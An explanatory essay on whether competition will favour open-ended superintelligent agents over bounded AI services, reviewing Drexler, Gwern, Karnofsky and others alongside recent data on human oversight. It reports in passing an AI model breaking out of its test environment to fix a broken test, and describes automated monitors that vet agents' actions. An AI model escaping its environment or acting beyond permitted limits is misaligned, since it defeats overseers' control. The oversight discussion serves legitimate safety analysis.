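# Would competition lead developers to build superintelligent agents rather than AI services?

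## What is the difference between an AI agent and an AI service?

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. An AI service does a bounded task on request and then stops, as a translation program does once it has returned the translated text. Superintelligence usually means AI that is far better than people at almost all intellectual work. Developers who knew how to build it could put the whole ability into one agent and give it a goal with no natural end, such as making a company as profitable as possible. Or they could divide the ability among many services and sell those, with each service doing one kind of task on request, such as designing engines or checking contracts.

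If agents did the work much better or more cheaply than services, firms and armies that used agents would gain an advantage over those that relied on services. Developers would then face competitive pressure to build agents, even if they thought services were safer. That pressure would be weak if services did nearly as well.

The blogger Scott Alexander compared agents with services in a 2019 Slate Star Codex review of a report by the engineer Eric Drexler, the main advocate of the services view. Alexander imagined a program like present AI that draws up plans for making paperclips and gives them to a person, who reviews them and makes paperclips 10% more effectively. An agent that devised and carried out its own strategies would do better, so Alexander expected "pressure to build the Bostromian agent eventually", meaning the kind of agent the philosopher Nick Bostrom had made famous. Drexler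 disagreed, and Alexander said he did not understand why.

Some of the disagreement is about facts that nobody had in 2019, especially how much a system gains by acting for itself. Some is about timing. According to Alexander, Drexler assumes that somebody will eventually build a dangerous agent, and hopes that superhuman services will exist by then to contain it. But much of the disagreement is about what "agent" means. In his 2018 talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler says that people at AI research institutes keep asking what an agent is, and that everybody answers that there is no sharp definition. Writers have used the word for a system that acts instead of only advising, for a system whose goal never ends, and for a single system that does everything. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two.

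### Acting or advising

The debate's standard example of an AI that only advises is Google Maps. It comes from Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell. In May 2011 Karnofsky was assessing the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), a charity that warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, and he made the comparison in a discussion with one of its supporters, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). The user enters a destination, Google Maps works out a route, and the user can then rule out a road and ask again, but the program "doesn't drive your car". Karnofsky saw no reason why a vastly more intelligent program could not work the same way, taking in data and a hypothetical action and printing a prediction of the result.

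Tallinn thought the arrangement was unstable because anyone could connect the predictor to a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the step that would best serve some measurable goal, and then takes that step.

A year later, Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) expressed the difference as two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating, from a data set, the action that would maximise some quantity. The tool then shows the user that action, its likely consequences and some other actions that score well, and leaves every action to a person. The agent executes the action itself. Since only the last instruction differs, a programmer who can separate the calculation from the execution can build either one. Karnofsky took this as good news, because nearly all existing software could run as a tool. It supports Tallinn's worry just as well, because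 the same small edit turns a tool into an agent.

Karnofsky reports that several people had already told him developers would choose agents to gain power quickly and outrun rival teams. He answered that a programmer that reckless would also ignore theories of safe AI, and that the remedy was security against people who launch unsafe agents. He left open whether such a race would happen.

Karnofsky also distinguished tools from oracles, as question-answering systems are called in this literature. The Singularity Institute discussed an oracle as a confined agent that had goals, and whose builders hoped to extract answers from it while preventing it from doing anything else. A tool has no goals, so there is no agent to confine. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, did not accept tools as a separate category. His *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) classifies Karnofsky's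 proposal under "planning Oracles".

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) found problems with both oracles and tools. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, summarises them. An oracle might steer its users towards easy questions, or change the world so that questions about it become easier to answer. A tool has no such motive, but it searches through possible plans, and a powerful enough search will find dangerous ones that no programmer foresaw. The essay's own argument, that agents will be both more economically valuable and more intelligent than tools, became the standard case for agents.

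### Bounded or open-ended goals

Under Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents, a self-driving car and a machine that aims to run the world are both agents, because both act. Drexler's work is largely an attempt to distinguish the two by how far their goals extend.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) defines services as tasks that a system performs for a client, typically delivering bounded results with bounded resources in a bounded time. Such a task may well require action, and an agent can perform it. In a 2018 talk, Drexler calls autonomous cars agents because they plan and make decisions in traffic, but each ride is still a service because its goal ends at the destination. Services contrast with open-ended agents, whose goals have no fixed task, budget or end date. An open-ended agent far better than people at almost all intellectual work would be an agentic superintelligence.

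A system's intelligence does not determine how far its goals extend. Drexler gives the example of a machine translator, which needs to know chemistry to translate chemistry books well and human motives to translate novels well. A perfect translator might therefore know more about the world than any person. It would still be a mathematical function that takes in one string of characters and puts out another, and Drexler does not count it as an agent.

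How far a goal extends matters for safety because staying in operation, gathering resources and becoming more intelligent help with almost any goal that reaches far enough into the future. Bostrom calls these convergent instrumental goals. They are mostly a waste of time for a job that ends within a few hours, and Drexler argues that they would make a typical service worse at its work.

Arguments about competition can go wrong unnoticed by treating pressure towards AI that acts as pressure towards AI with open-ended goals. A taxi company that replaces its drivers with software saves their wages, and its rivals must follow or charge more. That creates strong pressure towards AI that acts, but it doesn't favour a car with plans for next year, which would carry passengers no better than a car whose only goal is to reach the station. Even among Gwern's illustrations of what customers really want,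 only the "money pump" has no end point. The others are tasks that can be completed, such as finding a particular photograph or getting to a destination without driving.

A pressure towards open-ended goals therefore needs a separate argument. As the money pump suggests, the pressure may come from human aims that have no end, such as profit and military security. At present, people and organisations hold those aims and delegate particular tasks. Drexler expects organisations to go on pursuing power and resources with the help of AI services. An open-ended agent becomes attractive when handing over the whole aim works better than keeping it and using services for each task. Evidence that AI does more when nobody approves each step applies to cases like the taxi. It applies to cases like the company's board only if the same advantage carries over to deciding what to pursue in the first place.

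Agents and services are hard to separate in practice. A client can keep renewing a bounded task, and a system that gets a new task every morning in service of the same distant aim is hard to tell from one that has the aim itself. Training may also make a system more like an agent than its developers intended. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies make AI agentic because their users want it and it makes business sense, and that systems trained to be more effective tend to become more driven as well. It gives the example of OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to repair a broken test. This kind of behavior is dangerous, and it shows that giving a system a bounded task does not by itself limit the means it uses. But the example does not show a system keeping a goal after its task has ended.

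### One system or many

Drexler proposes comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a collection of services that together cover every task, including developing new services. If a client wants something that no existing service does, some services interpret the request, ask for clarification and suggest ways to meet it. Others build the new system, test it, monitor it in use and upgrade it when users complain. The new system may be a narrow program or an agent for a particular job. Drexler treats agents as one class of product among others, and thinks a general agent would add little to the collection.

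Most writers speak of artificial *general* intelligence, or AGI, and picture one machine that can learn to do anything. Drexler says that "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) plays the same role as "general" in AGI. Together the services can take on any task, but no single service needs to. Slate Star Codex compares this with physical technology: evolution produced one human body that can run, lift and fight, whereas engineers built the car, the crane and the gun as separate machines.

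CAIS also describes how AI could be used to improve AI without any one system improving itself. AI research consists of many technical tasks, such as designing a training algorithm, searching for a better network structure or building a benchmark. Services can take over these tasks one at a time, and each advance speeds up the rest. In this model, the available technology improves, but each finished product stays as its developers released it.

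Whether a collection of services could compete with a single agent depends partly on decomposability, which is how far developers can split a large task into bounded ones without losing quality or speed. It also depends on the efficiency gap, which is how much more value the best agent produces than the best set of services doing the same work for the same cost. If services produce £100 worth of work and an agent produces £110 worth for the same money, the gap is 10%. Residual value is what an agent would still add once services had supplied all they can. It could be large even if the efficiency gap is zero, if services cannot do some valuable work at all.

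The number of AI systems involved is a weak guide to whether they act as one agent or as separate services, because many agents can serve one goal. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had together solved a famous mathematical problem in a few days. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, the company now sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, giving them tools to message each other and encouraging them to achieve objectives together. Such a group is very different from a market of separate specialists. Other teams of agents are more like that market. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents cooperate efficiently when each treats the others like software that takes a well-defined request and returns a well-defined result. They have trouble when they must treat one another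 as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. The arrangement that works is close to the one Drexler describes, even though every participant is an agent.

### Three present systems

The simplest case is a chatbot that answers a question. One model does the work, it gives advice, and its task ends with the answer. A person who must approve its output before anything further happens is called a human in the loop. If a programmer strings several model calls together in a fixed order (summarise the complaint, look up the account, draft a reply), the result is a workflow, and the model doesn't choose the next step. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) describes an industry moving from this kind of single-shot question answering to systems that reason, plan and act.

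Coding agents have gone furthest in that direction. A programmer describes a fault, and the agent reads the code, edits files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail. It takes these actions itself, but its goal is normally limited to fixing that fault. Bigger jobs can take several agents. Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes how the researcher Nicholas Carlini set 16 agents to write a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions. The agents worked in parallel without active human intervention.

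Cognition's coding agent, Devin, is harder to classify. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* says Devin can watch a team's chat channel and take up a problem that nobody assigned to it, or notice a spike in a running system and start to investigate. Cognition's Silas Alberti expects 90% of agent sessions to begin this way within a year or two. Each repair is still a bounded task. The monitoring has no end date, which is one mark of an open-ended goal, but a job can continue indefinitely and still be narrow, as a night watchman's does.

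| System | Acts or advises | Goal | One or many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot answering a question | Advises | Bounded: one answer | One |
| Coding agent repairing a reported fault | Acts | Bounded: the repair | Usually one |
| Coding agent on permanent watch | Acts | Bounded repairs, no end date for the watch | Usually one |
| The team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem | Acts | Bounded: one theorem | Dozens of copies of one model |

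The last row refers to a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem from September 2026. According to the theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected that rewriting it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, would take years. Dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, with 13 million lines of code. According to Anthropic, the only human mathematical input was occasional instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, such as a remark that a certain construction "sounds high priority".

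Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The successful one used a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. Any agent could split a statement further or search the graph for unproved pieces that were ready to work on. The team's method was thoroughly agentic, since no programmer had set the order of the steps, as one would in a workflow, and nobody approved them one by one. But its goal was strictly bounded, because Lean either accepts a proof of the theorem or rejects it. Drexler could fairly call the whole project a service, and someone who expects agents to win could fairly cite it too. The project is good evidence for letting AI systems choose their own steps, but it doesn't show whether anyone gains by giving them open-ended goals.

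In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported a second run with more agents and less guidance. One lead agent and 999 helpers reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, with no researcher steering them and with general-purpose tools instead of the special graph. The researchers started them off with 47 lemmas from the September proof and a one-sentence sketch of the route. They also set the limits of the job beforehand, giving the agents 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it). During the run, the lead got 19 automatic reminders of how much time remained.

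## Does keeping people in the loop make AI systems too slow to compete?

Gwern's economic argument for agents starts from the fact that if a person must approve every step an AI system takes, the job can go no faster than that person. As AI gets faster, the human steps take up a growing share of the total time, so a firm gains more by removing them. Eventually it becomes profitable to replace the person with an AI that is worse in many respects, provided it is much faster or cheaper. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the change, "but the pressure will always be there".

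### The arithmetic of a slow step

The argument rests on Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 to show how little a program gains from extra processors if part of it cannot use them. Suppose people keep steps that took up a share h of the original time, and AI does everything else k times as fast as before. A job that took one unit of time now takes h + (1 − h)/k, so:

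speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Suppose a job takes people 100 hours and AI works 100 times as fast. If people keep half the job, they need 50 hours and the AI needs half an hour, so the firm finishes only about twice as fast as before. If people keep 5 hours of the work, the total falls to just under 6 hours, about 17 times as fast as before. Even with infinitely fast AI, the firm could finish at most 2 times as fast in the first case and 20 times as fast in the second.

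A rival with no people in the loop finishes the same job in one hour. The last column of the table gives the firm's time as a multiple of the rival's.

| Human time kept, out of 100 hours | Total time | Speed-up | Time compared with rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 50.5 hours | 2 | 50 times as long |
| 5 hours | 5.95 hours | 17 | 6 times as long |
| 1 hour | 1.99 hours | 50 | Twice as long |
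| 6 minutes | 1.1 hours | 91 | 10% longer |

If AI works k times as fast as people and a firm keeps a share h of the work for people, the firm takes 1 + (k − 1)h times as long as a fully automated rival. This multiple keeps rising as AI gets faster. If a job would take people 100 hours and the firm keeps 5 of those hours for them, it takes about 6 times as long as its rival when AI is 100 times as fast as people, and about 51 times as long when AI is 1,000 times as fast.

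These numbers overstate the pressure in most real work. The formula assumes that the human steps take as long as they did before, but AI can shorten them too, for instance by pointing a reviewer to the doubtful passages. It also measures only how long one job takes, and a firm with enough reviewers can finish many jobs a day even if each one waits for approval.

Most importantly, the formula leaves out delays that neither people nor AI can shorten. Suppose 50 of the 100 hours are spent waiting for a chemical reaction or a customer's reply, and people do 5 of the remaining hours of work. The firm then needs about 55.5 hours and its fully automated rival needs 50.5, so removing people saves only about 9% of the time. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark similarly argue in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) that more intelligence cannot reveal the effects of taking a drug for decades before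 those decades have passed. Keeping people involved therefore slows a firm most, relative to its rival, where everything else happens inside a computer.

### Trading and chess

High-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares many times a second, is such a case. If a human overseer accounted for half the delay in each decision, Gwern says, improving the program could at most double the speed of decisions. In real markets, the overseer's share of the delay would be even larger. Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill, in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), found that races between firms on the London Stock Exchange most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, while a person takes about a fifth of a second to react.

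On 1 August 2012 a faulty software update caused the American broker Knight Capital to send millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Gwern finds this unsurprising, arguing that no firm could stay profitable with enough people in the loop to catch such a fault in time. The American regulator fined Knight in 2013 for inadequate automatic checks on its orders, and since 2018 European Union rules have required firms of this kind to have a function that cancels all their outstanding orders at once. Regulators have not tried to bring back human review of each trade. People still approve the strategies, set the limits and decide when to stop, but they no longer make the individual trades.

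Chess developed differently. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played the first "advanced chess" match, in which both players could consult a computer. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. A few years later, players who weren't grandmasters were winning by letting programs do most of the playing and choosing well among the suggested moves. Two American amateurs won an open tournament this way in 2005. By Gwern's account, from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, decided more and more games, and people's role shrank to preparing openings.

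Chess programs have become much better since then. Correspondence chess best shows what people can still add, because its international federation lets players use programs and gives them days to think about a move. Nearly all games between the strongest players now end in draws. These players add very little even with plenty of time, so people's contribution shrank because programs got better at choosing moves, not because of the bottleneck Amdahl's law describes.

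That could happen in other work, but chess is unusually easy to hand over to machines because its rules never change and everyone agrees who won. Gwern also cites flying, where human error causes most accidents, and doubts that pilots make planes safer overall. That evidence is weaker, because accident records leave out the failures that pilots noticed and corrected.

### Tactical and strategic decisions

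Drexler agrees that competition will push people out of some decisions. He calls these tactical and gives missile guidance and financial trading as examples, since a slow response can mean a loss. Strategic decisions are less urgent but have higher stakes, and it is often unclear what would count as a good result. Drexler argues that people can keep making these decisions with little disadvantage, because an AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from.

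People can also plan slowly and still act fast. American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, yet it provides for immediate counterstrikes. A leader in a hurry could scan a list of good options and choose by instinct, or approve in advance a strategy that leaves wide discretion in an emergency. Drexler thinks surprises that require a completely new strategy at superhuman speed would be rare, especially for leaders who had used superintelligent advice to prepare. He therefore expects senior decision makers to keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them.

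The argument is strong where strategic decisions are infrequent. A board that spends one day on a plan for the coming year delays the work by less than 0.3%. But if AI carried out the same plan 100 times as fast, the year's work would take less than four days, and one day of deliberation would add more than a quarter to that time. To bring the delay back to 0.3%, the board would have to approve a hundred years' worth of work at a time. Few plans could speed up that much, because factories, customers and courts would still take time. Still, as AI gets faster, people can keep up only by making fewer and broader decisions.

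War is the hardest case for Drexler. A commenter on the blog post *Drexler on AI Risk* says military goals are harder to specify than the value of a portfolio, but worries that armies could probably find workable substitutes and would have a strong incentive to get ahead of their enemies. Gwern points to American drones. The air force struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee them, and there were signs that the pilots were becoming rubber stamps. By 2019, after years of promises to keep a person in the loop, Pentagon papers had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards. The decisions involved are still tactical in Drexler's sense, and nobody has proposed letting a drone decide whether to go to war. But the example shows that an official promise of human control can weaken without anyone openly abandoning it.

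### Chief executives and boards

In 2019, the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah debated what role people would keep at the top of a company. Shah expected people to stay in the loop for nearly all important decisions, at least until AI had helped to solve problems such as cancer and global poverty. He thought human chief executives would keep their jobs while AI advisers did most of the work. He compared this to his own use of Google Maps, whose directions he almost always follows after checking that they don't lead down a closed road.

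Shah himself raised the objection that companies with AI chief executives might outcompete the rest, but he didn't think the advantage would be large. The AI adviser does most of the thinking, so the person only needs to check that the plan makes sense, perhaps with help from other AI services.

Ngo did not dispute that checking would take little time or effort, but he replied that a person who only checks is no longer in the loop in any sense that matters. The AI does its own thing "while the human holds a finger over the stop button". The AI then acts as chief executive and the person as the board of directors. Ngo also thought a chief executive's job was a bad fit for a supposedly bounded adviser, because chief executives have clear measures of success, can take almost any kind of action and do almost entirely mental work, so advising one is nearly as hard as doing the job.

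Shah answered that people have a good deal of control over today's chief executives, compared with what they would have over a superintelligence pursuing a long-term goal. He agreed that an AI chief executive would be risky, but thought that even this was very different from a machine that maximises one quantity without limit. He admitted to being confused about whether such an adviser would have an open-ended goal at all. (Ngo's separate claim, that a unified agent would be more efficient internally, is about capability and doesn't depend on human delays.)

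A board can dismiss a chief executive and block a merger, but it learns most of what it knows about the company from that executive. Human directors can still supervise the executive because they understand the business roughly as well and can call in auditors. If the AI's plans were far beyond their understanding, they would need other AI systems to examine those plans, as Shah suggests, and their control would be only as good as those systems. If checking plans takes people little time, that answers the argument that oversight is too slow, but it doesn't settle how much control people keep.

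Anthropic already supervises its own agents partly in this way. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens, usually within seconds, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system picks out roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review. People receive about 50 of the most serious cases. As Shah predicted, this takes almost no human time, but Ngo would point out that people see very little of what the agents do.

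### How much people still steer

AI companies are a good place to measure how much of the work people still do, because they have the best models, compete hard with one another and do most of their work on computers. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" is level 4 on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). According to Mint, it means that the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found no work at level 5, where the AI would find a problem, solve it and put the solution into use with no person involved. Still, the change has been quick. In August 2025, most employees told Anthropic that they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work.

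Skye Jacobs reported in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* (2026) that AI was generating about 75% of new code at Google by April 2026, but engineers still guided the work and reviewed the results. A person can decide what a program should do and whether to accept it even when AI writes nearly all of it, so the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much people direct the work.

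At OpenAI, agents can now do some research tasks alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. With failure rates like these, a company still needs people to find out which attempts failed.

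AI development has become much faster with people still in the loop. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as models did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI). By Amdahl's formula, research would go twice as fast if people still did the work that took half the original time and AI did the rest instantly. But computing power also limits research, so METR's estimate can't be used to work out how much people still do. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, though Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published report.

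Ordinary software companies have gained less. *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, from UA.News, describes a study of more than 700 of them from 2021 to March 2026 by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard. After companies introduced coding agents, they produced 30% more code on average, but the number of software releases did not rise significantly. The time between submitting a change and merging it into the product grew by 49%.

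This looks like Amdahl's law, with human review as the step that limits overall speed. But the share of changes in which reviewers required corrections also nearly doubled. Unless reviewers had just become stricter, a company that dropped review would have released changes faster but with more faults.

Anthropic has hit the same bottleneck and has started to automate review as well. Claude now reads every proposed change to the company's code before it goes in. In a test on past changes, this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect this to happen across the economy, because any mental work that still needs people becomes a bottleneck, which increases the pressure to automate it.

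The division between tactics and strategy also appears in how people use coding agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of those about how to do it. This is close to what Drexler predicted, although many of the decisions people make, such as which feature to build, are only modestly strategic.

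Some evidence points the other way. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports that researchers examined roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude and found that more than half involved people delegating consequential tasks. People can delegate a consequential task without delegating the choice of goal, so both findings can be right. But this one makes it harder to assume that people won't delegate what matters most.

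### Do people stay because they add value or because rules require it?

The most detailed evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production*, by Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025). Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams that had built agents for real users and surveyed the developers of 86 systems in use or on trial. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied on people to check results.

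When the developers named their greatest challenge, 38% chose technical performance, which includes reliability, while only 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. The question wasn't directly about why they kept people involved, but the interviews suggest that reliability was the reason. Teams deliberately limited their agents because they couldn't otherwise trust the results. One team had engineers carry out the repairs its agent recommended. Only one let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automatic tests. Drexler notes that the law requires human oversight in parts of biomedical research, but most of these developers had a practical reason to keep people involved regardless of the law.

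The developers were also under little pressure to make their systems faster. Two thirds of the systems were allowed to take minutes or longer to respond, and the interviewed teams said that agents working at that pace were still about ten times as fast as people. A rival could have cut the delay further by removing the human check, but few customers would have noticed.

The survey is now a year old, and many of the teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which today's models far surpass. Pan and colleagues think human involvement may last as a deliberate design principle, but their own findings give some reason to doubt it. If people are involved mainly because agents make mistakes, their role should shrink as agents become more reliable, starting in fields such as programming, where a computer can test the result.

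AI models still fall short of good employees in some jobs. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and its *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its staff. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

But their judgement about what to do next is improving. Anthropic deliberately chose 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked Claude models to suggest the next step, showing them only the work up to that point. A second Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the suggestions with what the researchers did. The best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

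People would also still need to say what they want, even if AI systems had better judgement. Drexler argues that this makes oversight part of the work of a design project, since the aim is to satisfy the people who asked for it. An experiment at Anthropic shows how little time that can take. The company gave a group of AI agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best result the strong model could reach. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, although their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment themselves.

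## Would one unified agent be more capable than many specialised services?

Even if human approval took no time, services could lose to agents because they were less capable. Gwern argues that agents would be both more intelligent and faster than tools. Richard Ngo and the computer engineer Wei Dai add that one agent, or many copies of one, would be more efficient than a collection of separate services.

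### An agent can always do nothing

Gwern offers a "trivial proof" that an agent is at least as good as a tool. An agent can restrict itself to communicating, and then it is a tool. Where action doesn't help, the agent can hold back and match the tool, and where action helps, it can do better. In symbols, let T be the set of behaviours open to a tool, A the larger set open to an agent, and V(b) the value of a behaviour b. Since A includes everything in T,

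max V(b) over A ≥ max V(b) over T

The sign in the proof means "greater than or equal to", so agents and tools may be equally good. Gwern accepts that a reader could agree with the proof and still think agents are no more intelligent than tools.

The inequality compares the best behaviours available to the two systems, but a customer gets whatever behaviour training produced. Gwern therefore adds two conditions. The agent must have enough data to learn where it should stop acting, and it must look far enough ahead for exploration to be worthwhile. Rare disasters make the first condition hard to meet. If acting earns £2 more than advising on 999 jobs out of 1,000 but loses £5,000 on the remaining one, it loses about £3 a job on average, so the agent should only advise. But there is a 61% chance that nothing goes wrong in the first 500 jobs, and an agent that has learned only from those jobs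 will keep acting.

The proof also doesn't account for the resources needed to develop agents. Gwern admits that agents are harder to build and can take much more computation to train, but expects them to perform better in the end, with a lead that probably grows as computers improve and tasks get harder. This forecast needs evidence beyond the proof.

Drexler can make the same kind of argument in reverse. Since his services include agents for particular jobs, a client can order one wherever an agent is best. Drexler writes that anyone who thinks a general agent could do something the services can't has either misunderstood the model or rejects it as unworkable. Both arguments rest on the fact that adding options can't make the best available option worse. A developer can't learn from either argument how much the extra options cost or how often a poor one will be chosen.

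### Learning by choosing

Gwern's second argument is more substantial. A tool learns from a fixed set of examples that somebody else collected. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a score for the results and adjusts itself to score higher. Gwern argues that the ability to choose actions also makes a system better at learning and reasoning, and describes useful choices at five levels:

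- **Computing an answer.** An attention mechanism lets a translation program look back at whichever words matter most for the word it is about to write.
- **Training.** A program can pick the examples a network studies next, such as those it still gets wrong.
- **Collecting data.** A network that has seen 99 dogs and one cat will learn to answer "dog" every time. If it can ask for new pictures, it can ask for cats.
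- **Designing the network.** A program can search for the best number and arrangement of layers, which researchers used to find by trial and error.
- **Acting on the outside world.** DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that human players never had.

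In theory, choosing which data to collect can bring very large gains. For example, a system might need to find the temperature at which a material fails, to within one degree, in a 1,000-degree range. If somebody else tests samples at random temperatures, the system needs roughly 1,000 results. If it can choose the temperatures, it tests the middle of the range, discards the half that can't contain the answer and repeats. Ten tests are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In general, the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). Real problems are rarely this simple. Gwern says that adapting the design of one common kind of experiment as results come in can bring gains of 50% or more.

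A system that can't choose its actions sometimes learns almost nothing. Gwern imagines a robot arm moving at random near an object. If a successful grip takes ten correct movements in a row and there are ten options for each, random movement succeeds on average once in ten billion attempts, so a recording of it would contain almost no successes to learn from. An agent can repeat the movements that brought the arm closer to the object and build on them.

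Choosing does help with learning, but this gives a developer little reason to sell customers an agent, because the choosing can happen while the product is being built. Drexler points out that researchers have used reinforcement learning to train attention in image-recognition networks and to design new networks. The finished network still only labels pictures. Attention is now part of nearly every large language model, including models that only translate. AlphaGo did have to act to learn, but only on a Go board, and its developers could test the finished program before anyone used it.

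Gwern's argument is stronger when a system has to keep learning from its own effects after release. So many drivers follow Google Maps that its advice changes the traffic, and sending each driver down the quickest road can slow everyone down. A system that also controlled the traffic lights could detect this and correct it. This is a good reason to let the system act, but it would still be a specialised service that manages traffic.

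### Where the intelligence comes from

In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (May 2023), the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak gave a different reply, proposing that large language models do for intelligence what forklifts do for strength. People usually think of intelligence as belonging to an individual who uses it for their own ends, but they don't think of strength that way. Barak is much weaker than the strength athlete Olga Liashchuk, who can carry 300 kg for 24 metres in under 20 seconds, but with a forklift he is stronger than she is.

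Developers first train such a model to predict how a piece of text continues, in a stage called pretraining. Very hard problems can be posed as text prediction. Barak gives the example of showing a model all of last year's physics papers and asking it to predict the next one, which it could not do well without understanding physics. The model has no aim beyond the prediction. To get an agent that trades shares, a developer adds instructions and some further training, but Barak estimated that the underlying predictor would still account for 99.9% of the computation. Pretraining involves trillions of small corrections, too many for any system to act and wait for the outcome before each one.

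Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people won't always stay in the loop, but disputes Gwern's claim that agents are *more intelligent* than tools. If most of an agent's intelligence comes from a predictor that its rivals can also use, acting adds little intelligence. Barak also infers that many competing agents are more likely than a single dominant one.

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo answered that a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent and that competition gives developers a reason to do it. Barak had also said that the conversion is easy. If both are right, developers will build agents even though the predictor supplies the intelligence.

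The figure of 99.9% is now out of date. In July 2025 xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining. If the two stages use equal amounts of computation, training the predictor takes half the total. Reinforcement learning also did much to turn chatbots into systems that can work through a long programming job, so it is hard to still call it a light addition to a finished intelligence.

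Barak's broader point has held up better. Reinforcement learning works on these models because pretraining has already made them good enough to get some attempts right. A model without pretraining would have the same problem as the robot arm, because it would almost never find a valid proof by chance. Much of the added training also uses bounded tasks that a computer can mark, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a program that must pass its tests. This training makes models better at acting, but doesn't require anyone to give them open-ended goals.

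Long tasks also give a system less feedback to learn from. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks in *Questions about the Future of AI* whether progress will slow as tasks lengthen, since a system may have to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job properly. At 50 word-pieces a second, a model writes 360,000 in two hours. Pretraining on that much text would provide 360,000 corrections, while the two-hour task provides a single judgement of the result. For a system learning to run companies, that judgement could take years, unless the system can train in a simulated market. Open-ended agents would therefore get the least practice at the long tasks that are supposed to be their advantage over specialised services.

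Gwern objects to the idea of a predictor without agency because people with aims wrote most of the text that language models train on, so a model that predicts it well must learn how agents behave. Gwern thought this danger was mostly theoretical until GPT-3 turned out to be good at imitating agents. Drexler now agrees that the distinction between predictors and agents is thin. His 2023 update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, notes that these models became intelligent without goals but will readily play the part of a system that has them.

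### One package or many parts

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Ngo predicts that unified agents will eventually overtake services because they will have a more efficient internal structure and will try harder to improve themselves.

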